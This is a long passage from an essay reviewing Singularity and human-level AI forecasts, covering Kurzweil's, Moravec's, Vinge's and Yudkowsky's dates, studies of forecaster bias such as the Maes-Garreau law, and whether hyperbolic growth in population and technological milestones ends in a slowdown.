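Papworth compared the calculation to a joke forecast that Elvis impersonators, whose numbers had grown from 170 to 85,000, would make up a third of the world's population by 2019. The comparison is a little unfair, since Yudkowsky gave a reason for the acceleration. His argument against Kurzweil also seems sound, though limited: a trend that human researchers produced need not continue at the same rate when much faster researchers take over. If human-level AI arrived in 2029 and the series held, the blow-up date would be 2033.

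### The argument over brain-based estimates

The range of estimates for the brain's computing power has not narrowed since Moravec's first attempt. The funder Coefficient Giving published an investigation whose author considered 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second plausible but cautioned readers against relying heavily on the numbers. Sandberg and Bostrom, whose figures Grace quotes, estimated that simulating the brain's individual neurons and their signals would take 10¹⁸. Tim Dettmers argued in 2015 for at least 10²¹ and concluded that a Singularity this century was unlikely. *Comments on The Singularity is Nowhere Near* (2021) disputes that minimum. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Simulating every neuron takes more computing than reproducing what the neurons achieve together, just as simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator takes more than doing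 the sum.

The table shows how far each figure would move a hardware date, compared with Moravec's estimate of 1998.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Shift if computing doubles every year | Shift if it doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1970s | 10¹² | 7 years earlier | 13 years earlier |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | 3 years earlier | 7 years earlier |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | none | none |
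| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | 7 years later | 13 years later |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 10¹⁸ | 13 years later | 27 years later |
| Dettmers | 10²¹ | 23 years later | 47 years later |

Kurzweil wrote that errors of several orders of magnitude would shift the prediction by a relatively small number of years. This is true when computing doubles every year, which puts the highest and lowest figures in the table 30 years apart, but much less so when progress slows and the gap grows to 60 years.

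Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that even a perfect estimate of the brain's computing power would not help, because the date depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about intelligence and algorithms, and how much computing power it takes to build AI at each level of knowledge. The first is easy to chart, the second is much harder to measure, and people know almost nothing about the third. As knowledge grows, the hardware requirement falls, while the available hardware increases. At some point the available hardware will be enough, so AI is predictable in the long run, but people have charted only the available hardware. Yudkowsky compares forecasters who study the retina and chip prices to someone searching for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

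He also argues that a match between computers and brains in calculations per second should be no more informative than a match in watts. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AI should have arrived when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy so differently. They use computation differently as well.

Defenders of hardware forecasts can reasonably reply that more computation has repeatedly improved AI, whereas more electricity alone never made a program more intelligent. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argued that AI improves at the pace at which researchers get faster machines. He could point to the 1990s, when computers began to read text and recognise speech soon after researchers finally got faster machines. Since then, computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude and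 the number of researchers by only a few, so it makes sense to start with computing power. The effects of computing power and researchers' work are also often hard to separate. Neural networks, for example, were an old idea that became far more useful when computers were fast enough to train large ones.

Computer chess gives some idea of how much hardware and software each contribute to progress. With modern software and 1995 hardware, a team could have won the 1995 computer world championship on about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget. With modern hardware and 1995 software, it would have needed less than a thousandth. By this measure, hardware contributed much more. But no realistic amount of hardware would bring the 1995 program up to today's standard, so better software was also necessary.

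The progress of the 2020s strengthens the defenders' case considerably. Companies built larger models with far more computing power, and the models improved across many subjects at once, as we would expect if Moravec was broadly right about what had held AI back. Defenders add that the boom came when researchers had machines with roughly the computing power he had specified. They concede that it came years later than he expected, but argue that serious research can only begin once the hardware is cheap enough to experiment with. That is reasonable, but it means that AI is unlikely before the crossing date and could arrive an unknown time after it.

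### The 2029 forecast in December 2026

With three years to go, 2029 looks like a good forecast for human-level AI. AI systems already do better than most specialists at a wide range of intellectual work, including parts of mathematics and programming. They do not yet meet the definition Kurzweil gave in the 2024 interview in *Ray Kurzweil*, that human-level AI must equal or beat any human at anything. Even if they take a few years longer than he expected to meet it, he will have been much closer than his critics. By his account, several hundred experts met at Stanford in 2000 to discuss the prediction, and about 80 percent agreed that human-level AI would come but thought it would take a hundred years.

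In *The Singularity has been postponed*, the economist Quiggin (2026) wrote in October that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away. This joke about a date that keeps receding fits Moravec better than Kurzweil, who has predicted 2029 since 1999.

The result of Kurzweil's calculation has held up better than its steps. *Halfway to the Singularity* points out that, by his own data, $1,000 bought about 10¹⁴ calculations per second in 2023, a hundredth of what he had forecast. The software did not come from working models of the whole brain either. The Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves objected in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011) that Kurzweil's timetable needed a massive acceleration in brain science. They were right that brain science would not keep up, but wrong to think that AI had to wait for it. Developers instead trained neural networks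 on huge amounts of text, and made up for expensive computing by spending vastly more than $1,000.

Suppose someone in 2005 had put the true 2023 price of computing into Kurzweil's calculation. If computing power per dollar doubled every year after 2023, $1,000 would buy as much computing power as a brain has in about 2030 instead of 2020. With the same nine years for software, human-level AI would arrive in 2039, which now looks like a worse forecast than 2029 despite the more accurate input. If AI does reach the human level in 2029, it will be because higher spending and a different kind of software happened to make up for the slower hardware, so the result would support Kurzweil's date more than his way of calculating it.

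Chance is also a partial explanation, because people who reasoned from computing power published many dates, and some were bound to be close. In 1999, Yudkowsky used similar reasoning to give 2020 as the most realistic estimate for an AI that improves itself beyond human control of the process. Kurzweil's other forecasts give little reason to expect precision from him. *Halfway to the Singularity* reports that volunteers on the forum LessWrong judged 42 percent of his 1999 predictions for 2009 true and 46 percent false. For 2019, they judged 24 percent true and 67 percent false. Many of the failed predictions for 2009 had come true by 2020, so he was often right about the direction but too early.

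Kurzweil deserves credit for the broader idea that cheaper computing would lead to human-level AI within a few decades, which most experts rejected at the time. But human-level AI in 2029 would be little evidence for a Singularity in 2045. That date originally required $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and *Halfway to the Singularity* projects at most 10¹⁹ by then, ten million times too little.

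## The Singularity expected around 2005, and how it was received

At the turn of the century, some people expected the Singularity far sooner than Moravec's or Kurzweil's calculations implied. They discussed 2005, 2006, 2008 and 2010, and all four years passed without one. These dates were guesses, judgements and plans, and none came from a fitted curve, as Panov's blow-up date of 2004 did. Most came from Vinge, Yudkowsky and Dan Clemmensen, who wrote on the Extropians email list, a discussion group for people hoping to overcome the limits of human life through technology.

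| Stated in | By | Date | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Vinge | 2005 to 2030 | Forecast |
| 1996 | Clemmensen | Within ten years | Guess |
| 1998 | Yudkowsky | 2005 | Target |
| 2000 | Yudkowsky | 2010, preferably 2005 | Target |
| January 2001 | Yudkowsky | 2008, in a range up to 2020 | Forecast |
| October 2001 | Yudkowsky | 2005 to 2020, with nine-tenths of the probability | Forecast |
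| January 2002 | Yudkowsky | 2005 to 2020, more likely 2008 to 2015 | Forecast |

### Vinge's range

Vinge gave 2005 only as the early end of a range, writing that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He named the years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for 30 years. A fixed year avoids the problem that "within thirty years" refers to a later date each time someone repeats it.

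Vinge based his belief largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, which brings his range closer to a calculation than the other dates in the table, but he fitted no curve and chose no threshold. He described a workshop in August 1992 at which most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in 10 to 40 years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is nearly the same as Vinge's range. But participants disagreed widely about the hardware estimate behind his range. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that they might fall short by a factor of ten billion, in which case, Vinge wrote, there might never be a Singularity.

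He also wrote that if no Singularity was coming, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. Few forecasters offer such an early test of their predictions. The result was mixed. By 2009 Moravec was complaining that costs were falling more slowly, but hardware kept improving.

Vinge still thought the range reasonable in 2003, according to a note in *Technological Singularity* (2013), a reprint of his essay. The reprint also gives what he considered the strongest argument against a Singularity, that people might never learn to organise powerful hardware into a superhuman mind. He put it as a half-joking law that the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware. Each doubling of computing power would then add the same amount of ability, so what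 computers can do would grow only linearly while hardware grew exponentially, and predictions of AI based on the hardware trend would be much too early.

### A target with a deadline

By 1998 Yudkowsky had T-shirts that read "Singularity 2005". He explained that 2005 was a target date and that his forecast was the same as Vinge's, between 2005 and 2030.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) set a target date of 2010, "with 2005 being preferable", and described how to reach it. Volunteers around the world would write the core of an AI as open-source software, which anyone may use and change. Companies would adopt it as a tool for writing and correcting programs, and an industry would grow up around it. A nonprofit institute would then pay for a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person at first but able to redesign itself repeatedly. Yudkowsky said he was describing how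 to change the future, not projecting its course.

Yudkowsky based these years on a deadline. He believed that nanotechnology, the construction of machines at the scale of molecules, would lead to weapons capable of destroying humanity, and he wanted a superhuman AI to exist first to prevent this. He called 2010 the probable deadline for building the AI in time and "not the most likely date" for the Singularity. He accepted that both technologies might develop more slowly. He wrote that people could not count on finishing by 2005 or on having until 2020.

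Because the date was a target rather than a forecast, news of faster progress in nanotechnology would have been a reason to bring it forward, even if AI research had made no progress.

The target also depended on people and money. In *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, his 1 January 2000 announcement of the plan, Yudkowsky gave a target date of 2010, assuming work would start soon. He expected the institute to begin with one or two full-time developers, and conceded that even a couple of dozen staff might not be enough to finish by 2005 or 2010. Elsewhere he wrote that he would have a reasonable chance of reaching 2005 if someone gave him a hundred million dollars a year, but nobody did. The Singularity Institute opened in July 2000, and Yudkowsky soon marked much of the plan as obsolete because he now thought a private team might manage with fewer resources.

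Missing this target counts against Yudkowsky's sense of urgency as well as his plan, since nobody has built the weapons he feared.

### Forecasts of 2006 and 2008

Yudkowsky, by contrast, offered his forecasts as statements about what would happen. By January 2001 he had moved his estimate from 2025 to 2008, and he explained why in *Re: What's in store for 2008?* (Yudkowsky, 2001). His main reason was that he had worked out how to build the AI himself on a network of ordinary computers. He had previously imagined the whole human race pooling its computing power and programming skill to do it.

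He had also cut his estimate of the brain's computing power by three or four orders of magnitude. Neurons work at only about 200 steps a second, and he now thought the brain needs so many of them mainly to make up for their slowness. Nanotechnology and several other fields had also advanced faster than he expected. Finally, he had stopped asking how absurd it was to expect a state pension and started asking how soon he had to do things to get them done before the Singularity.

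The lower estimate for the brain looks like part of a hardware calculation. If computing power doubles every 18 months, an estimate 1,000 to 10,000 times lower brings the date forward by 15 to 20 years, and Yudkowsky's date moved by 17 years. But he did not present 2008 as the result of such a calculation, and he gave more weight to his own design. The point about pensions is not evidence for an early date, because a person with things to finish before an uncertain event has reason to plan for an early date even though this does not make the event come sooner.

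Yudkowsky had published a hardware calculation, the one whose 2001 version gave 2021. An earlier version had put human-equivalent computers at around 2035. When the economist Robin Hanson criticised the calculation in 1998, Yudkowsky replied that it illustrated positive feedback and did not describe a plausible course of events. He said he believed the Singularity would happen because he thought he could bring it about himself. He expected to need less than five years, given as much computing power as a human brain and a team on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

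Yudkowsky's estimate was for a project he hoped to lead. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, note that managers are often good at estimating how long a project will take, as long as they are not directly involved in it. They also argue that work that needs new ideas is much harder to schedule than work that needs effort and money. Yudkowsky's plan needed new ideas, and nobody had tested the ones he had.

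In *Re: Posthuman Politics*, written in October 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) gave a 90% probability that the Singularity would occur between 2005 and 2020. He would extend the range to 2025, but no further, if nobody organised a drive for the Singularity. He considered a Singularity in 2050 "absurd" and not worth planning for, barring a nuclear war or a violent revolt against machines. Three months later, in *Re: When Singularity?*, Yudkowsky (2002) kept the range of 2005 to 2020 and considered 2008 to 2015 more likely.

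He later said he had arrived at these figures by starting from his real guess, around 2008 to 2015, and widening that range at both ends until the Singularity no longer seemed very likely to fall outside it. The nine-tenths therefore reflected his own confidence, and he had no record of past forecasts to check it against.

In 1996, Clemmensen predicted a Singularity within ten years. In *Re: We're stuck with each other*, Clemmensen (2002) warned readers to be careful with the resulting date of 2006 because it was arbitrary, though he still thought it "not completely ridiculous". As far as he knew, everyone else who had revised a forecast had moved it earlier, towards his own. He added that if change is exponential, most people will not notice the evidence until the Singularity has almost arrived, and that if it takes only one breakthrough, an individual or a small group could bring it about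 without warning.

The argument about missing evidence answers an objection to the guess of 2006 but does not support it. If there would be no visible signs four years before a Singularity in 2006, then seeing none in 2002 does not count against that date. The same argument could be used equally well to defend 2016 or 2066.

People also attributed these dates to the wrong forecasters. In January 2002 one member of the list wrote that he had thought Yudkowsky was predicting 2006. After searching the archive, he had concluded that a year earlier Yudkowsky had put the Singularity between 2008 and 2025. Yudkowsky knew of nobody but Clemmensen who predicted 2006. He did not recall predicting 2008 to 2025 but took the other man's word for it. That range looks like a misreading of Yudkowsky's statement that he had moved his estimate from 2025 to 2008.

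### Hanson and More against Vinge's timing

The first organised criticism came in 1998, when Hanson, the philosopher Max More and others commented on Vinge's essay. They mostly disputed what Vinge expected to happen immediately after superhuman minds appeared, rather than his date range of 2005 to 2030. He thought these minds would design better ones so quickly that the world might change completely within a month or two, or even a day or two.

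Hanson thought this expectation came from imagining an engineer who keeps making himself one percent smarter, with each improvement no harder than the last. He argued that people usually make the easiest improvements first. Students learn the most valuable concepts early, and factory workers' productivity rises more and more slowly with practice. Computers had made chip engineers far more capable for decades, but chips had not improved any faster because designing them had also become harder. Hanson also doubted that the time chips took to double in performance had shrunk in proportion to the growing number of researchers, though he asked whether anyone had figures.

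If Hanson was right about chips, each doubling took more work than the last, which would weaken the case for the blow-up date in Yudkowsky's series or remove the date altogether. His examples of students and factory workers are weaker evidence against Vinge, who was writing about minds that could redesign themselves. Students and factory workers learn a fixed subject or task with the brains they already have.

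More had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but saw no reason for it to lead quickly to anything much more intelligent. Human scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not managed to raise it. A machine that thought like a person but faster would still have to wait for experiments, raise money and work with slower people and organisations. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity gains became visible. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", and thought that large improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

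This objection does affect the date, because Vinge defined the Singularity by superhuman intelligence. If More was right, human-level AI could arrive in 2029 and the Singularity decades later.

Another participant in the 1998 exchange objected to relying on trends, recalling how he and his son had calculated when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. He argued that people had focused in turn on population, energy use, space travel and computing, each time choosing the quantity that was about to peak. Even if computers could already model an insect's intelligence, he added, making them a million times more powerful might just produce "a lot of very fast insects". Damien Broderick, who liked the idea of a Singularity and had written a book about it, also thought 2005 was too early. He mentioned dates from 2020 to 2050 and ruled out the next decade.

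Vinge's reply did little to defend his timing. He thought the most likely outcome was an extremely fast takeover by superhuman intelligence. The second most likely was that no Singularity would happen, because people would never learn to manage complex software. He called it foolish to bet on any of this. Hanson gave up on the discussion, complaining that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon the Singularity would come but was "not willing to elaborate on or defend them". The complaint seems fair, since Vinge had given a range and a general reason for it, but no steps that a critic could check.

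### Encouragement and doubt on the Extropians list

Between 2000 and 2002 members of the list argued about the dates themselves. In October 2000, Andrew Lias, in *Re: Eliezer S. Yudkowsky' whopper* (2000), called it foolish to assert that an intelligence explosion would happen before any given time. He wrote that it might come by 2020, in 2520 or tomorrow, if some obscure line of research succeeded. He pointed out that AI researchers had repeatedly embarrassed themselves with overconfident dates, and that many outsiders now treated the field as a joke.

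Eugene Leitl (2000) thought this was too harsh. He replied in the same discussion that people can assign probabilities without knowing the date. Barring a global disaster, he thought a Singularity was extremely unlikely the next day and most likely slightly after 2020, and he would be surprised if it had not happened by 2050.

Lias then admitted that he would be just as surprised and had private guesses, but he objected to publishing them. He argued that people who tied their warnings to a year would end up like evangelical Christians who announce the date of the rapture. When the date passed, they would look foolish and nobody would listen to their next warning. Since he thought the Singularity might turn out very badly, he did not want to lose the public's attention when it mattered most. He recommended saying only that it might well happen within the lifetimes of people then alive.

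The two men therefore disagreed more about whether to give dates in public than about the future. Lias's advice would have protected the group's reputation, but a forecast as vague as his is hard to test, so it gives outsiders little evidence of how good the forecaster is.

Yudkowsky's decision to move his date to 2008 drew both applause and doubt, sometimes from the same person. Jim Fehlinger, in *What's in store for 2008?* (2001), began with "Hooray!" and was glad that critics had not worn Yudkowsky down. He remembered earlier dates of 2035, when he would be 83, and 2025, and was pleased that the new one would come before he had paid off his mortgage. But he could not see a Singularity coming from the technology he expected by 2008, which included ordinary desktop computers with ten-gigahertz processors and gigabytes of memory. He thought that even all the computers on the planet together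 would be too crude to compare with a brain. He hoped for a radically new kind of hardware, but did not expect anyone to be manufacturing it reliably by 2008.

Fehlinger was right about the memory but too optimistic about the processors, which still ran at around three gigahertz in 2008. His conclusion about that year was correct. He shared Yudkowsky's enthusiasm and accepted steady progress in computing, but still rejected the date.

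Leitl joked in 2001 that anyone who names 2040 or 2050 can avoid looking foolish by escaping into a home for the elderly "or into the dewar", the flask in which companies store frozen bodies in the hope of reviving them. He had made the same joke a year earlier about his own date of 2050. Yudkowsky replied seriously that he did not want to look foolish either, but that people who could not bear that risk would plan for 2040 when the Singularity was likely to come much sooner. He said he was stating his range in public so that events could prove him wrong.

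### Do forecasters choose dates to suit their own lives?

The joke assumes that forecasters choose dates late enough to avoid embarrassment. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, suspected instead that they choose dates they could live to see. Some of her colleagues hoped that a superhuman AI would show them how to become immortal by copying their minds into computers. For a talk in 1993, she collected public predictions of when such copying would be possible and compared them with the years in which the predictors would turn 70. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the years matched in every case.

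Maes did not keep the data. Kevin Kelly, a former editor of Wired magazine, tried to repeat the exercise with predictions of the Singularity in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (The Technium, 2007). His law is that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the lifetime of the person making them. He named it after both Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed a similar hope.

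Kelly reported that in half of his cases the forecaster would live to see the Singularity, assuming a life of 100 years. This is much weaker than what Maes had found, partly because half is not "most". Under Kelly's assumption, a 40-year-old could also choose any date in the next 60 years and still count as a confirmation. To show that people place the Singularity just before they die, Kelly needed dates bunched at the end of their expected lives.

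He also offered an explanation that does not involve fear of death: people place their predictions within their own lifetimes because the world changes so fast that they find it hard to imagine what will happen later.

Some of Kelly's dates were wrong as well. A critic on the forum LessWrong complained that Kelly's table listed the philosopher Nick Bostrom as predicting a Singularity in 2004, when Bostrom had spread his probability over the twenty-first century and beyond. For Yudkowsky, the table gave only 2005, the low end of his range, and omitted that he allowed for 2020. This made his forecast look earlier and more precise than it was.

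Some of the people who predicted dates around 2005 fit the pattern better than others. Vinge, born in 1944, turned 70 in 2014, three years before the middle of his predicted range. But Yudkowsky, born in 1979, expected the Singularity to come when he was about 30. When someone on the Extropians list wondered whether young people expect faster change, Clemmensen answered that he was in his fifties and expected the Singularity sooner than Yudkowsky did.

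Armstrong and Sotala tested the idea on a larger set of forecasts. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI since 1950, and 95 of them gave a date for human-level AI or something close to it. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the middle of a range and rounding down, so Vinge's forecast becomes 2017 and Yudkowsky's becomes 2012. This method is fairer than taking the first year of a range, but it still discards the forecaster's uncertainty.

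They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy in 55 cases, and only 12 of those dates (22 percent) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports another check on a later version of the data. If people placed AI at the end of their own lives, the expected wait would fall steeply with age, from about 50 years for a forecaster of 30 to about ten for a forecaster of 70. The correlation between age and expected wait was −0.017, which is practically zero.

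These tests are good evidence against the charge as it applies to human-level AI. AI Impacts points out that they are weaker evidence about the Singularity, because human-level AI would not by itself save anyone from dying, whereas uploading or a Singularity might. Wishful thinking could therefore affect predicted dates for uploading or a Singularity more. Nobody has tested this with data as good as Armstrong and Sotala's.

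### Always about twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala instead found that predictions often put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 did so, as did 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions that had already failed, most of them from before the 1990s, showed much the same preference. According to the post *AI timeline predictions are we getting better*, predictors have an incentive to name a date a few decades away, because they get credit for addressing an important problem and are "safely retired" by the time the date arrives.

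Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that Armstrong and Sotala's data did not separate experts from non-experts. They had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than a model or argument. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, so their finding that experts predict no differently from other people has no support. Armstrong then recounted the dates by the predictors' actual backgrounds.

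| Group | Dates 10 to 25 years ahead | Dates more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The preference for dates 10 to 25 years ahead still appears in every group except the last, although Armstrong called the data incredibly sparse. In the table, people who had chosen to work on human-level AI were the most optimistic about it. They may have known more than others, or joined the field because they already expected quick success.

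Forecasters who favored such dates may still have been sincere, since someone who sees no working design but can imagine one may honestly expect it in two decades. The pattern is a problem because it hardly changed over half a century. Forecasts based on real knowledge of the remaining work should have become shorter as the work got done. Even so, a forecast of "twenty years" will be correct one day, and those made around 2010 may prove close.

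Vinge's forecast fits the pattern, since the middle of his range was 24 years ahead. But Clemmensen and Yudkowsky named dates about ten years away, when they would still have their reputations to lose, so the incentive to protect their reputations cannot explain their choice.

### What became of the dates

Yudkowsky had grown wary of forecasts by 2006. When a member of another email list asked what to do about irresponsible predictions that the public believed, Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Anti-singularity spam*, answered that popular futurism was "screwed up far beyond the point where I could repair it". He has also disowned his early writings. He wrote that readers should treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, whose opinions he does not share. This covers the target dates and the message calling 2050 absurd, but not his January 2002 message,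 which repeated the range of 2005 to 2020.

The Singularity did not occur within that range or its extension to 2025. One miss is compatible with sound judgement, because someone who gives a range a 90% probability should expect to miss one time in ten. Still, anyone who in 2001 gave at least a 50% probability to a date after 2020 gave the actual outcome at least five times as much probability as Yudkowsky did. His rejection of 2050 may prove more accurate. If superhuman AI arrives around 2030, he will have been about ten years too early.

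Vinge's range is the only one that has not ended. As of December 2026 it has four years left, and AI has advanced so far that superhuman intelligence could well arrive in that time. If it does, Vinge's 25-year range, which he reached without a formula, will have been right.

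## The view that the acceleration ends in a slowdown

Some people accept that change has accelerated for centuries, or even billions of years, but expect no Singularity because they think growth will slow before the curve's blow-up date. Modis and Korotayev hold this view about the milestone lists, and Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, holds it about population. Population is the easier case to judge, because we have counts for the whole period since the 1960 paper.

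### Population since 1960

The 1960 formula predicted world population well for three decades. Umpleby lists two checks published in Science: James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" in 1975 and Umpleby's own article in 1987. In both, population was on or above the formula's curve.

The table continues the comparison, with the formula calculated for the middle of each year. The 1990 count comes from Cohen's *How Many People Can Earth Hold?* (1992), the 1994 count from Moffett (1994), and the 1997 count from Discover's *End of the Population Explosion?* (1997). The 2023 count is a World Bank figure that Yakovenko uses, and the latest count comes from DeGeurin's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

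| Year | 1960 formula | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3 billion |
| 1990 | 5.1 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 1994 | 5.7 billion | 5.6 billion |
| 1997 | 6.3 billion | 5.8 billion |
| 2023 | 54 billion | 8.1 billion |
| 2026 | 480 billion | 8.3 billion |

The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula started to become less accurate around 1993, which is consistent with the table. By 13 November 2026, the population predicted by the formula had become infinite, while the actual population was about 8.3 billion.

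The 1987 check was correct, but it did not reveal that growth had begun to slow. The formula requires the growth rate to rise every year, from 1.7 percent in 1970 to 2.1 percent in 1980 and 3 percent in 1994. Actual growth peaked at 2.1 percent around 1970 and then fell, dropping below the required rate at some point in the 1970s. Population stayed above the curve until the 1990s only because faster growth earlier had put it there. Testing whether a trend is slowing therefore requires checking the growth rate as well as the total.

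This is also why people date the departure so differently. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* puts it in the mid-1960s and Korotayev in the early 1970s, when growth was at or near its peak. MacEachern dates it to when the total fell behind.

The biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". That is true of the formula, though the 1960 paper recommended smaller families. According to Shendruk, the birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960, but the population is still growing because death rates have fallen too.

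### The receding date

If the world population N followed a hyperbola, a straight line drawn through the values of 1/N for any two years would reach zero at the same date. Discover's article gives half a billion people in 1650, 1.13 billion in 1850, 2.5 billion in 1950 and 5.8 billion in 1997, and Yakovenko gives 8.062 billion in 2023.

With N as world population in billions, 1/N fell from 0.400 in 1950 to 0.172 in 1997, or by about 0.0048 a year. At that rate it would reach zero 36 years later, which puts the blow-up date in 2033. Between 1997 and 2023, 1/N fell only from 0.172 to 0.124, or by less than 0.0019 a year. At that slower rate it would reach zero 67 years later, in 2090.

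| Line through | Reaches zero in | Years away at the later date |
|---|---|---|
| 1650 and 1850 | 2009 | 159 |
| 1850 and 1950 | 2032 | 82 |
| 1950 and 1997 | 2033 | 36 |
| 1997 and 2023 | 2090 | 67 |

The second and third lines agree almost perfectly, which in 1997 would have looked like strong evidence for a blow-up in the early 2030s. Over the next 26 years, the date moved 57 years further away. Bad data cannot explain the change. The first date is sensitive to errors, since raising the 1650 population estimate by 10 percent would move it to 2040, but modern counts are much better. Changing the 1997 figure by 100 million in either direction would shift the last date by only about four years.

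The size of the jump follows from the fact that, on a hyperbola, the number of years left until the blow-up date equals one divided by the current growth rate. When growth peaked at 2.1 percent in 1970, the date was 48 years away, in 2018. If growth then settled at 1 percent, the calculated date would always be a century ahead. If growth kept slowing, the date would move later by more than a year every year, and if population stopped growing, there would be no date.

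### A peak instead of an explosion

Yakovenko had data up to 2023 but fitted the hyperbola only to the years from about 1700 to 2000, and treated the counts after 2000 as a departure from it. This fit gave a blow-up date of 2030.

In Yakovenko's record, which begins in 10,000 BC, population grew almost exponentially for the first seven thousand years, multiplying by 2.7 about every 2,800 years. Growth then accelerated gradually, along a curve that reaches infinity in AD 3130. Around 1700, the speed of growth roughly quadrupled, and population moved onto the steeper curve that does so in 2030. Yakovenko attributes this break to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. As evidence, he shows that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose in proportion to population from 1700 to 2000.

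If Yakovenko is right, the 1960 paper fitted one curve to two different processes. By his account, the best curve for the data before 1700 would have given a date eleven centuries away from the paper's, because nothing in those data showed that steam engines were coming.

To describe the years after 2000, Yakovenko changed the divisor in the formula so that it can never reach zero:

N = C/√((2030 − t)² + 32²)

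Here population equals C, which is 263 billion, divided by √((2030 − year)² + 32²). In 1800, 2030 was 230 years away, so the 32 made hardly any difference and the curve was practically a hyperbola. In 2030 the divisor falls to 32, which gives a maximum of 8.23 billion people. The curve then descends as a mirror image of its rise, so the formula gives 5.82 billion for both 1998 and 2062.

The formula fits past counts well, and the figure of 32 years comes from the data. But population was still rising in 2023, so the data can't show how it will fall. The predicted decline of 2.4 billion in 32 years comes entirely from the symmetry of the formula. In Yakovenko's formula, the time scale of growth, which is one divided by the growth rate, never drops below 64 years. He compares this to a human lifetime and suggests that the bend occurs because a society of mortal people cannot change faster.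 The idea is interesting, but his only evidence is one bend in one population.

The latest population count is already above the maximum Yakovenko predicted. His formula gives about 8.19 billion people for October 2026, but DeGeurin reports around 8.3 billion. The comparison isn't exact, because DeGeurin's figure comes from the United Nations and Yakovenko fitted World Bank figures, which he found slightly lower in recent years. Still, growth would have to stop almost immediately for his peak to be right.

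Demographers expect a more gradual change. Space Daily's *We often assume humanity will keep multiplying* (2026) and Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026) both report the United Nations projection that population will peak at 10.3 billion in the 2080s. There are signs that the peak may come earlier. 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a study by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a colleague. They found birth rates trending downward in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of stabilising in any.

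| Forecast | Highest population | Date of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Yakovenko | 8.23 billion | 2030 |
| Fernández-Villaverde and colleague | 9.0 billion | 2056 |
| United Nations | 10.3 billion | mid-2080s |

All three expect the growth to end, which counts against the hyperbola, but they disagree by half a century about when. Discover's article quotes the demographer Wolfgang Lutz's 1997 projection that population might reach 10.6 billion within 80 years and would probably never double again. His projection is close to the current United Nations one, whereas the date given by the line through 1/N has moved by 57 years since then.

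Yakovenko was still presenting his result under the title *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions* in 2026. In the 2025 paper he allows that the decline may come "a decade or two" late, and calls such a delay minuscule on the scale of human history. That concession is hard to reconcile with his argument for 2030. He rejected 2040 and 2050 because his formula could not match the counts after 2000 with either date. A peak in 2045 would therefore show that the formula was wrong, even if he was right that population would soon decline. He has replaced one exact year with another, which can be checked within four years.

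According to Yakovenko, the Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza made an earlier attempt to date the slowdown, predicting in 1996 that the yearly increase in population would peak around 2007. Kapitza later revised the date to 2000, after the increase had begun to shrink.

### The milestones as half of an S-curve

Modis used the same list of milestones as Kurzweil but reached the opposite conclusion. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), their long dispute is almost entirely about whether human progress is exponential or in the middle of an S-curve.

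Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, measures progress by the complexity each milestone adds. He assumes that all the great milestones are equally important, and that a milestone's importance is the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. The complexity added is therefore inversely proportional to that interval. A milestone that came 50 years before the next one added twice as much complexity as one that came 100 years before the next. Modis then plots the running total of complexity against the milestone's number, from 1 to 28, instead of the year.

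On this graph the logistic curve and the exponential fit about equally well, except at the last point, where the exponential is too high. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* also observes that the points could be read as half of a logistic curve or as a run towards a singularity. Modis chose the logistic curve, on which the 28th milestone (the internet and the sequencing of the human genome) comes almost exactly halfway to the ceiling. The intervals between milestones on such a curve shrink until the halfway point and then lengthen.

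The two curves give very different dates for the milestones that follow.

| Milestone | Logistic curve | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2033 | 2009 |
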